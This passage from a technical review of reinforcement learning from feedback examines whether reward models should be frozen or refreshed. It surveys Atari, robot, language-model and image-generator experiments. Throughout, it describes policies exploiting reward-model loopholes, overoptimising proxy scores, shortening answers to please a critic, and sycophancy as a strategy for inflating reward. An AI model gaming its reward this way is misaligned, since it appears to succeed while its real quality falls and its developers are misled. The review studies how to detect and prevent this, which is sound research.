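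This is extrapolation error, because the reward model had no labels on skilled play. The labels it did have were not outdated, since a lost point is as bad for a skilled player as for a beginner. The test was also severe, because an untrained agent covers far less useful behaviour than a pretrained language model.

### New agents trained on a frozen reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested freezing under more favorable conditions. They trained agents on nine Atari games using demonstrations by an expert player and up to 6,800 simulated labels, and retrained the reward model every 100,000 steps. They then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This reward model had learned from every stage of a successful run, including the skilled play at the end.

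A new agent trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing one, even though a finished model should make a game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

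Joint training sometimes produced similar drops in the score, but they were temporary. Once an agent uses a loophole often, clips of it come up for labelling, and the next reward model gives that behaviour a lower reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

These failures would have been hard to predict from the reward model's accuracy. In most games, its predictions matched the true score reasonably well on the successful agent's own play. The match was closer over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

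New labels help only if they are correct. Human annotators in Pong and Breakout prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so an agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. More labels from the same annotators would not fix this.

### Relabelling stored experience

Algorithms that reuse experience store each step's state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, and train on random samples from it long afterwards. If the reward model has changed since a step was stored, the stored reward is out of date.

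Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for simulated robots, adjusts its Q-value estimate to make

(Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²

small, where r is the stored reward and V(s′) the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the old reward model gave a certain leg movement 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.2. If the buffer holds 300 examples with the old reward and 100 with the new one, the Q-value reflects an average reward of 0.65. The agent therefore goes on favouring the movement after the annotators have corrected the mistake.

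Christiano and colleagues avoided stale rewards by using algorithms that discard experience after using it, but these algorithms need many more steps of practice. Ibarz and colleagues kept a buffer of past experience without rewards, and computed the rewards with the latest reward model each time they sampled a batch. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stored the rewards and relabelled the whole buffer after every reward-model update. Relabelling needs another pass of the reward model over old data, but no new human labels or practice.

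Relabelling is enough here because the rest of each stored step stays correct. The simulated physics doesn't change, and SAC calculates V(s′) from the actions the current policy would choose. An old answer from a language model may need importance weights as well as a new score.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 simulated comparisons. The comparisons came 70 at a time, so the reward model changed about 20 times. Over ten runs, relabelling significantly improved performance. Exploration before the first labels, which gave the teacher more varied clips to compare, improved it further. The test covers one task and compares relabelled with unrelabelled buffers, not an updated reward model with a frozen one. If anything, it shows a drawback of updating, because developers who update a reward model must also refresh their stored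 rewards to keep them consistent with it, which a frozen reward model doesn't require.

Two recent papers continue this practice. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) relabels all stored experience after each update, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between updating the reward and the policy of a simulated robot arm. Both take their labels from AI models instead of people, which makes repeated labelling easier.

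### Rewards that work for only one agent

A reward model that changes along with an agent only has to suit the agent's behaviour at the time. For example, a robot might learn to stand from early versions of the model and to run from later ones. A new robot trained only on the last version starts on the ground, where that version may give poor guidance. The first robot's success is therefore weak evidence that the final version is sound.

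McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained one agent alongside a reward model, then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from random starting parameters. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons collected in 50 rounds, but the first agent trained for anywhere from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, and five new agents on each reward model.

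More practice improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. A developer who judged the reward models by the agents trained alongside them would have chosen the ones worst for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labelled clips were the cause. With 8 million steps of training, the agent practised for 160,000 steps between rounds of labelling, compared with 20,000 when the total was 1 million. It soon ran well, so most of the clips showed good running. With less practice, the clips covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. The reward model from the longer training may therefore have fitted good running closely but been little use for teaching an agent how to get there. Its labels lacked the early stages of learning, the reverse of the problem in Pong.

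In another experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first agent, which trained alongside the reward model, rarely visited the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent for its reward model. The five networks made different errors, so averaging reduced the highest ones. Averaging barely changed the first agents' scores, so the benefit would not have been visible from those scores alone.

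An error in the reward matters only if it changes which behaviour the agent ends up choosing. In a simpler grid world, longer training moved the learned reward further from the true one, but new agents did not get noticeably worse. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also describes a learned reward that differed significantly from the true one but still produced a good policy.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

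More recent work gives a better result for frozen rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed human-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects simulated preferences between its episodes and those of a fixed reference policy, and refits the correction. It is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already ranks two episodes correctly, and to favor lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's where the ranking is wrong.

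They then froze the repaired rewards and trained three new policies for each task, each with a different random seed. These training runs were much longer than those used during the repair.

| Task | Training steps per policy during repair | New policies at that length | Much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 384,000 | Near-optimal | Improved |
| Controlling vehicles that merge onto a highway | 8 million | Near-optimal | Same or better |
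| Giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient | 1.5 million | Near-optimal | Eventually deteriorated |

The method's design may explain why these rewards worked for new policies when McKinney and colleagues' rewards often did not. McKinney and colleagues' first agent kept the skills it had learned under earlier rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restarted the policy from the same parameters each round, so every repaired reward had to guide a policy through all of training. If a reward failed early in training, the next labels could correct it.

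The insulin result shows that a successful retraining test applies only to the amount of training tested, because a longer run can reach behaviour that no policy showed during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how much a policy can improve with a frozen reward.

Collecting new labels also works badly if the labelled episodes are too alike. In a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes, the written reward also gave the agent credit for visiting a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. An alternative method for repairing the reward compared only episodes from the current policy. These kept to the route towards the sprinkler, so the new labels never covered the tomatoes elsewhere. Comparing the policy's episodes with those of a separate reference policy avoided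 this problem, even though the reference policy watered only a few tomatoes.

A fixed reference policy can saturate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a case in which the trained policy beats the reference but a better choice still exists. The reward already ranks the two policies correctly, so further comparisons between the two change nothing and the trained policy never finds the better choice. In the experiments, the trained policies still made large gains and beat the reference in all four tasks. Results were largely unchanged when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. Adding comparisons between the current policy's own episodes slowed early progress on the pandemic task but eventually gave a better policy.

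### How far the results apply to language models

All these experiments concern extrapolation error, because a move in a game or a step by a robot earns the same true reward whichever policy makes it. They provide no evidence about step labels based on π0's chance of finishing a problem.

Most of the game and robot agents began with random behaviour or a few demonstrations, whereas a language model can already write competent answers before reinforcement learning begins. If the reward model was trained on labelled examples of those answers, it should be most reliable at the start of training, the stage at which McKinney and colleagues' new agents had trouble. Their result is more relevant to a developer who reuses an old reward model to train a different language model.

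A capable starting model also makes a KL penalty more useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the penalty can produce a good language model even with a flawed reward, because the reference policy is already good. Their own reference policies were too weak for the penalty to work this way. Penalties of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed did not match the repaired rewards.

Most of the reward models in the game and robot experiments were small networks trained from scratch, often on a few thousand comparisons. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may judge unfamiliar answers much better, but the language model being trained also has far more ways to exploit the reward model's errors. So the experiments show that frozen rewards can fail in this way, but we can't infer from them how far a language model could drift before its reward became unreliable.

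Even a programmed score can fail to match what people want. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated walker on its standard programmed reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, they taught it to use both legs. Helpfulness and good writing have no programmed score, so language model experiments with repeated labelling have to use a strong reward model as the judge.

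## Language models judged by a stand-in for human preference

Many researchers use a gold reward model to test whether fresh labels help a language model. This large scorer supplies the labels in place of people and later rates the trained policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested their reweighted labels this way.

### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the design to models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these choices to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores, or used the proxy for best-of-N sampling. The policy never received the gold score, so they could plot the gold score next to the proxy's score as optimisation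 went on.

The design's weakness is that the gold model has faults of its own. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose among 30,000, it picked one about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so the experiment counted it as better than "A sponge".

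Gao and colleagues call the gap between gold labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate invented sources, the gold score rises as the policy learns to invent them, and the experiment records an improvement. Tests of fresh labels are especially vulnerable because the gold model both supplies the new labels, including its errors, and judges the outcome. These tests can show that updating keeps a reward model in line with the gold model, but not that the gold model is right.

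### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Under reinforcement learning against a frozen proxy, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, counted from the starting policy's score, follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α governs the early gain and β governs how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. At the peak the slope is zero, so α − β ln d − β = 0, which gives

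ln d = α/β − 1.

The gold score at the peak is βd. The gain disappears once ln d reaches α/β, where d is e times its value at the peak. A policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence therefore returns to its starting gold score, whatever the values of α and β.

With the illustrative values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.48 standard deviations of the gold score, at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. If β is 0.25 instead, the peak moves to 16 nats and the gain falls to 1.01. Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so a somewhat more robust reward model allows much more training before the peak.

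The formula cannot hold right at the start, where its slope is infinite. The corresponding curve for best-of-N sampling, d(α − βd), was tested more strictly. Gao and colleagues chose it using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

Several of their other results bear on how developers should use a frozen reward model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score, so a limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to the other. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. With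 fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes through the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, but one pass through four times as many raised it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given number of labels can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers from one fixed policy. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gold gain grew roughly as

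√(min(ln M, K)).

This form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Their model treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so no use of them can gain much more than √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. Drift beyond about ln M nats brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Each extra nat of useful drift therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and going from 5 nats to 10 takes about 150 times as many.

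That is a severe drawback of labeling only π0's answers. The theorem assumes that researchers choose the pairs to compare without any information about their quality. Answers from a partly trained policy violate this assumption because earlier labels have already made them better than average, so collecting new labels on them can in principle avoid the limit.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict what fresh labels would gain. Suppose that developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

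d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using k rounds instead of one increases the gain by βd ln k. In the illustration, splitting the same 55 nats into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.48 to 3.53. The researchers expected the formula to fail for very short rounds but left testing this to others.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model marked the better one. They trained a new proxy from the same initial checkpoint, then trained the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very weak KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Nearly all the results cover eight random seeds.

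In each round after the first, developers have to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the main options for the labels, the reward models and the policy.

| What to carry over | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All rounds together; a sample from every round, with the total held at 1,000; the newest round only | All rounds together did best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats; sampling was slightly better than the newest round only |
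| Reward models | The newest; the average or the minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies; the average and the minimum gained most from larger ones |
| Policy | Restart from the original model; continue from the last policy; start partway between the last round's starting and final parameters | Restarting was the most reliable; continuing was the worst |

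In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at high divergence under every way of combining labels, as long as the policy restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every option. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer with each round. But when Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores, the gap widened again at high divergence in every round.

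The version that used only the newest labels gives the clearest evidence that fresh comparisons help. Its fourth reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first, but a later policy had written the answers, and the gold score no longer collapsed. When Wolf and colleagues kept all the labels, the fourth reward model had 4,000 comparisons, so much of that option's further advantage probably comes from quantity. Sampling from every round without increasing the total helped only slightly. To fully separate the effects of freshness and quantity, they would also need a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of π0's answers. The first round was also a weak baseline, since 1,000 comparisons are few by the standards of Gao and colleagues' experiments.

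New labels could not undo some of the damage to the policy. When each round continued from the last policy, training overoptimised again in the second round, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of entropy: after so much training, the policy's answers varied too little for it to find better ones. Starting each round from parameters partway between the last policy's and the earlier ones gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger proxies, but the worst-affected seeds did not recover.

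Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the last policy, so that distances add up from round to round. Continuing from the last policy did worst here, but that doesn't refute the prediction, because the formula describes short rounds that each stop before much goes wrong, while Wolf and colleagues let each round run far past its best point. A developer who wants to continue from the last policy therefore has to refresh the reward model before overoptimisation sets in. Restarting avoids this risk but throws away the earlier policy training and limits how far the final policy can move from the original model.

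### Updating after every batch

With shorter rounds, repeated restarts take too much compute. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the reward model and the policy a little after every 64 comparisons. At Google DeepMind, they used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and 200,000 training prompts. A separate reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, stood in for the annotators. It sampled each choice from its predicted preference probabilities, so its labels were noisy, like human labels.

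They compared four methods:

- The offline method collects every label on the starting model's answers, then trains one reward model and one policy.
- The periodic method collects new labels every 25,600 comparisons, then retrains both models from their original parameters on all the labels so far.
- The online method updates both models after each batch.
- Information-directed exploration is the online method with a better choice of which answers to compare.

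The last three did much better than the offline method with the same number of labels. Information-directed exploration did best, matching the offline method's performance at 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes from both frequent updating and careful choice of comparisons, so updating alone accounts for only part of it.

The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict the preference for every pair of answers. The algorithm then selects the pair with the most varied predictions for labeling. On a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, predictions varied widely for the pair "positive" and "Neutral". They varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on that pair would have given the reward model almost no new information.

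Asghari and colleagues treated the offline method fairly in one important respect by saving its policy at regular intervals and keeping the version with the best win rate on separate test prompts. Late overoptimisation therefore did not lower its result. But the same Gemini-based model supplied the labels and judged the final answers. Their larger figure, a thousandfold saving at 1 million labels, comes from extrapolating the offline curve to 1 billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

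Frequent updating didn't prevent collapse by itself. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then lost much of their performance, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than their remedy. For a sampled pair of answers, the ordinary update multiplies the direction that makes the first answer more likely by

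p − ½,

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the first answer wins. The remedy, which they call an affirmative nudge, adds a small positive number ε to this. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so if p is 0.7 the two answers have weights of +0.20 and −0.20. With an invented ε of 0.05, the weights become +0.25 and −0.15.

A constant added to every reward usually cancels out on average, as a baseline does. It may not cancel here, because the algorithm often trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers instead of a plain sample. When it doesn't cancel, it favours the kinds of answer the policy already writes. This may help because making a bad answer less likely frees probability that can go to unscored text, and the constant keeps more of that probability on familiar answers. In the experiment, adding the constant stopped the collapse without a lower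 learning rate.

### Training directly on a fixed set of preferences

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they can overoptimise too. DPO's loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises above its value under π0. Suppose both answers have a probability of 10% under π0, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which may have no labels.

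*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked this by measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The win rates followed the same curve, d(α − β ln d), with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A correction for answer length changed the win rates but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The decline seen under a frozen reward model can therefore also occur without a separate reward model to exploit, when the policy is trained on a fixed set of labels.

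In online versions of these methods, the current policy generates new pairs of answers during training. Asghari and colleagues cite a comparison by Tang and colleagues (2024) as showing that online methods clearly outperform offline ones. They attribute this to better coverage, since an online policy keeps shifting the labelled answers towards better ones. In their own experiments, fresh labels helped more with a reward model than without one. Updating the policy directly from each new choice worked somewhat better than their offline method but fell well short of the online method with a reward model.

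The reward model probably helps by getting more training data out of each label. In the online method, it also scores answers that the annotators never compare. For every 64 labelled pairs, the algorithm trains the policy on about 256 pairs, three quarters of which are scored only by the reward model. A direct method can learn only from the 64 labelled pairs.

In a more recent experiment, online DPO improved when it was allowed to drift further from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied β, the strength of the pull towards that policy. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. On the usual scale, a model with that much of a lead would win about 99% of comparisons. The proxy and gold ratings both rose, so the policy did not use the extra freedom only to exploit the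 proxy. However, the reported divergences were small, 0.061 and 0.887 after smoothing, and the experiment had no offline runs for comparison. It may have ended before the gold rating would have started to fall.

### When the policy trains its own judge

Once developers retrain a reward model on the policy's answers, the policy influences its own future rewards. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this influence can make repeated rounds of RLHF fail, which they call alignment collapse. In this failure, the policy exploits an error in the reward model, its answers become the next training data, and the retrained reward model keeps or strengthens the error.

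Their derivation begins with the policy's parameters θ and the reward model's parameters φ. For any policy, let φ*(θ) be the parameters that best fit labels on that policy's answers, and let J(θ, φ) be the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty. A change in θ affects J directly and also through the next reward model, so the full gradient is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only the first term. To compute the second, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more. This is equivalent to ordinary training with a correction added to each answer's reward. The correction measures how far training on that answer would move the reward model towards giving the policy higher scores.

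The exact correction is too expensive for a large model. A simpler version considers only the answer's effect on its own score. If the reward model gives a score r, the true quality is U, and the reward model is fitted by squared error, the correction is

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² measures how easily the reward model's parameters can change the score. An answer that scores 5 but deserves 3 gets a deduction of 1 if ‖∇r‖² is 0.5. In effect, the policy loses in advance some of the reward that correct labels would later remove. Gauthier and colleagues call training with this correction foresighted policy optimisation.

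The correction helps only if the new labels are sound. If annotators overrate flattery, training the reward model on flattering answers raises the scores it gives them, and a policy that accounts for this has a further incentive to flatter. Gauthier and colleagues themselves describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overestimating reward.

Since developers don't know U, they must estimate the correction. Gauthier and colleagues estimate it from the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, they assume the answer is still overrated and deduct more.

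They first tested the idea on a toy problem with ten-dimensional actions, where true quality has a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small network trained on the latest 50 samples. Under ordinary repeated training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. It reached the peak when they added the correction, which they calculated from the true quality. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger model helped ordinary training substantially. As with reweighted labels, a small model fitted to recent samples is accurate only near them.

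In their language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight answers and was trained on the one with the highest corrected or uncorrected score. A frozen Llama model supplied the preferences, and the researchers retrained only the reward model's final layer. A separate model then compared answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

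| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction from score changes, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction from true preferences, against correction from score changes | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The method with the larger gain consulted the source of the labels while choosing among answers, which gave it information that developers would not have for free. Some of that gain may come simply from better selection. The method that developers could use had a small advantage, with nearly half the questions tied and a one-sided p-value of 0.029. Ordinary training did worse than a corrected version, but this does not prove that it collapsed in this test. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum,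 which is generally untrue of neural networks.

The danger is more credible for some ways of refreshing than for others. Wolf and colleagues saw improvement over four rounds when they restarted the policy each round, and they got the best results by keeping the old labels, which still penalise errors that no longer appear in the latest answers. But their experiment was far shorter than 500 rounds. They also point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO produces. The standard proof that repeated retraining converges therefore does not apply.

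## Measuring a frozen scorer's accuracy while the policy trains

A falling gold score shows that training against a frozen reward has gone wrong, but it doesn't show how accurately the scorer ranks the policy's current outputs. To measure that directly, researchers can save the policy at intervals, generate new outputs from each saved version, and compare the frozen scorer's ranking of those outputs with a more reliable one. A frozen scorer always gives the same output the same score, so any loss of accuracy comes from changes in the outputs.

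Two studies from autumn 2026 ran this test and got different results. A frozen image judge lost most of its agreement with outside scorers, while a frozen math critic ranked answers about as well at the end of training as at the start.

### A frozen judge of images

Some image generators can also interpret images, so the same model can produce a picture and judge whether it matches the prompt. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained one such model, Scale-RAE, on its own judgements. The reward was the model's raw score for answering "Yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt.

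The experiment compared four versions of this training. The judge either rated how well the image matched the prompt or measured how accurately the model could remove noise added to the image. It used either a frozen copy of the starting weights or the weights being trained. All four versions had the same trainable policy parameters, and each ran for 2,000 steps with five random seeds and no KL penalty.

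| What the judge rated | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval, in points | Distance from typical images (limit 0.414) | Variety (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.345 | 0.91 |
| Match with the prompt | Shared with the policy | −9.4 | 0.378 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.267 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Shared with the policy | −0.2 | 0.245 | 0.56 |

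GenEval tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. With the frozen prompt-matching judge, the reward rose in every seed, while the average score from three outside models trained on human preferences fell. Training with the noise-removal judge did little harm to GenEval scores, but the judge's own score rose by only about 0.2, so training barely tested the judge under strong optimisation.

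Chen and Pan measured the judge's accuracy by the rank correlation between its scores and the outside scores on the current policy's images. The correlation is 1 when the two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved about 12 nats from the starting model.

The images looked normal, so a filter for strange outputs would have missed this failure. The trained policies stayed below the table's limit on improbability, which only 5% of the starting model's own images exceed. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van. A policy can be 12 nats away and still produce ordinary images because KL divergence also rises when the policy produces certain ordinary images much more often than before.

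Some of the fall in correlation could be a side effect of selection. Training pushes the policy towards images that the judge scores highly, and if the remaining scores are close together, their order is a weaker guide to quality. The outside scorers are also imperfect models. However, three people also compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each one. Excluding ties, they judged the starting model's image more faithful than the frozen-judge policy's 68% of the time, though they saw no clear difference in visual quality. Together with the drop in GenEval, their judgements of faithfulness are still good evidence of a real loss.

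Refreshing the judge on its own labels did not restore its accuracy. Chen and Pan trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they had the judge label the current policy's images, trained it on those labels, and froze it again. Its correlation with the outside scorers recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first refresh but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round. When the judge overrates an image, its label contains the same error, so this refresh adds new images but no new information about their quality. The result is therefore weak evidence about refreshing with outside labels, which helped in the gold-model experiments.

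### When the judge shares the policy's weights

Freezing did keep the judge from changing as the policy trained. When the judge shared the policy's weights, each policy update also changed the judge. Chen and Pan treated the reward as a constant when computing the update, so training never adjusted the weights directly to raise the judge's scores. The judge still changed as a side effect of the policy learning to make different images.

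The test set, fixed before training, had 300 prompts, each paired with one image that satisfied it and one that did not. The frozen judge scored the better image higher 81% of the time, and that figure could not change during training. The shared judge's accuracy fell to 63%, and to 59% when the worse image was a near miss. With the shared judge, the gap between the rise in the judge's score and the change in the outside score was larger in all five seeds than in any frozen-judge run.

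So a judge that changes with the policy can be worse than a frozen one. Updating the judge helps only if something pushes it towards correct judgements, and nothing did in this case.

### Repair with a few outside scores

Chen and Pan's repair keeps a fixed judge and adds a small number of outside scores. They let the judge change along with the policy for 250 steps, then freeze it. In a separate set of runs, freezing the judge removed 89% of the effect of shared weights, but the outside score still fell by 0.54 standard deviations. It fell by about as much (0.58) with a judge frozen from the start, so the evidence for the 250-step delay is weak.

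The outside scores made the larger difference. Replacing the judge's scores with the three outside models' scores on one image in 16 reduced the fall from 0.54 to 0.03.

The full method also chooses which images to check. It compares the locked judge's score for an image with the score the policy's current weights would give. If the current score is much higher, training has probably inflated it. When the differences in a group of 12 images are unusually large, the outside models score the three images with the largest differences. The method then fits a straight line to the errors found in those three and uses that line to correct the other nine scores. The locked judge also scores each image at four levels of added noise, so the image has to match the prompt in several versions.

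| Training | Share of images scored from outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 | Seconds per step, Scale-RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 49.5 | 73.0 | – |
| Locked judge only | None | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.5 |
| Locked judge, some outside scores | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.6 |
| The same with four noise levels | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 2.9 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.9 |
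| Three outside models only | All | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.4 |
| Separate vision-language model only | All | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.4 |

The results came in the same order on Show-o2, a second image generator with a different design. Training gave worse results when the three outside models scored every image than when they scored one in 16. With full coverage, the average score they gave rose by 1.39 standard deviations, much more than in the other runs, so the policy had probably begun to exploit them too. Combining a weak judge with a few outside scores therefore worked better than using either source heavily on its own.

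A KL penalty did not achieve the same result. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths with five seeds each, and no run both learned as much as the repaired version and kept the outside score from falling. These runs used the judge that shared weights with the policy, so they don't show whether a KL penalty would have been enough with a frozen judge.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

The mathematics study used the kind of critic that PPO trains. At the last token of an answer, the critic's prediction of success can replace checking the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Unlocking the Critic* and called it Reward-Free Policy Optimization, because it needs no outside reward once the critic exists.

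They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary PPO, using a program to check 563,200 answers. They took the policy from step 700 of this run and the critic from step 800, froze the critic, and trained the policy further without checking any more answers. The reward was

1 if v − b(ℓ) > 0.52, and 0 otherwise,

where v is the critic's prediction at the last token, ℓ is the answer's length and b(ℓ) corrects for the critic's habit of marking down long answers. They fitted the correction and the pass mark once, on 512 checked answers, and the resulting rule agreed with the checker on 93.4% of them. The same critic served as the baseline.

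Three runs of 310 to 378 steps stayed stable without a KL penalty. After 300 steps, one of them averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 40.0% for the starting policy and 41.8% for a policy trained on checked answers. Each step took 421 seconds instead of 582, because there was no critic to update. (The original PPO run had cost about 900 GPU-hours, but it also produced the starting policy.)

Li and colleagues then applied the frozen critic to answers from different stages of training. They measured AUC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the two runs, AUC changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps, and neither slope was statistically significant. For the second run, the 95% confidence interval extends to a fall of about 0.06 over 310 steps. That fall would be far smaller than the change in the image judge, though the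 two measures are not directly comparable.

The choice of measure also makes the result less reassuring. The reported values, between about 0.93 and 0.97, match AUC pooled over all problems, and a critic can score well on that by recognising which problems are hard. When the critic saw only the first 512 tokens of each answer, its pooled AUC was 0.96, but its AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.48, no better than guessing. With whole answers, this within-problem AUC was about 0.84, so the critic did learn to tell attempts apart. But it could have lost much of that ability as the policy trained without a large fall in pooled AUC.

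The pass mark also showed a clear sign of drift. The share of answers that passed was higher than the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1 point at the start, and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. The true success rate on training problems rose from about 52% to 53 or 54%, so only 1 or 2 points of the roughly 6-point rise in the pass rate were real. When the checker instead supplied the reward for a random half of the answers, the gap among the other half was 2.6 points.

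### Length, pass marks and unfinished answers

The critic was much easier to exploit when its score served directly as the reward. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, so a policy could increase its reward by writing shorter answers. In one early run with the raw score, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on separate problems fell by 17 points.

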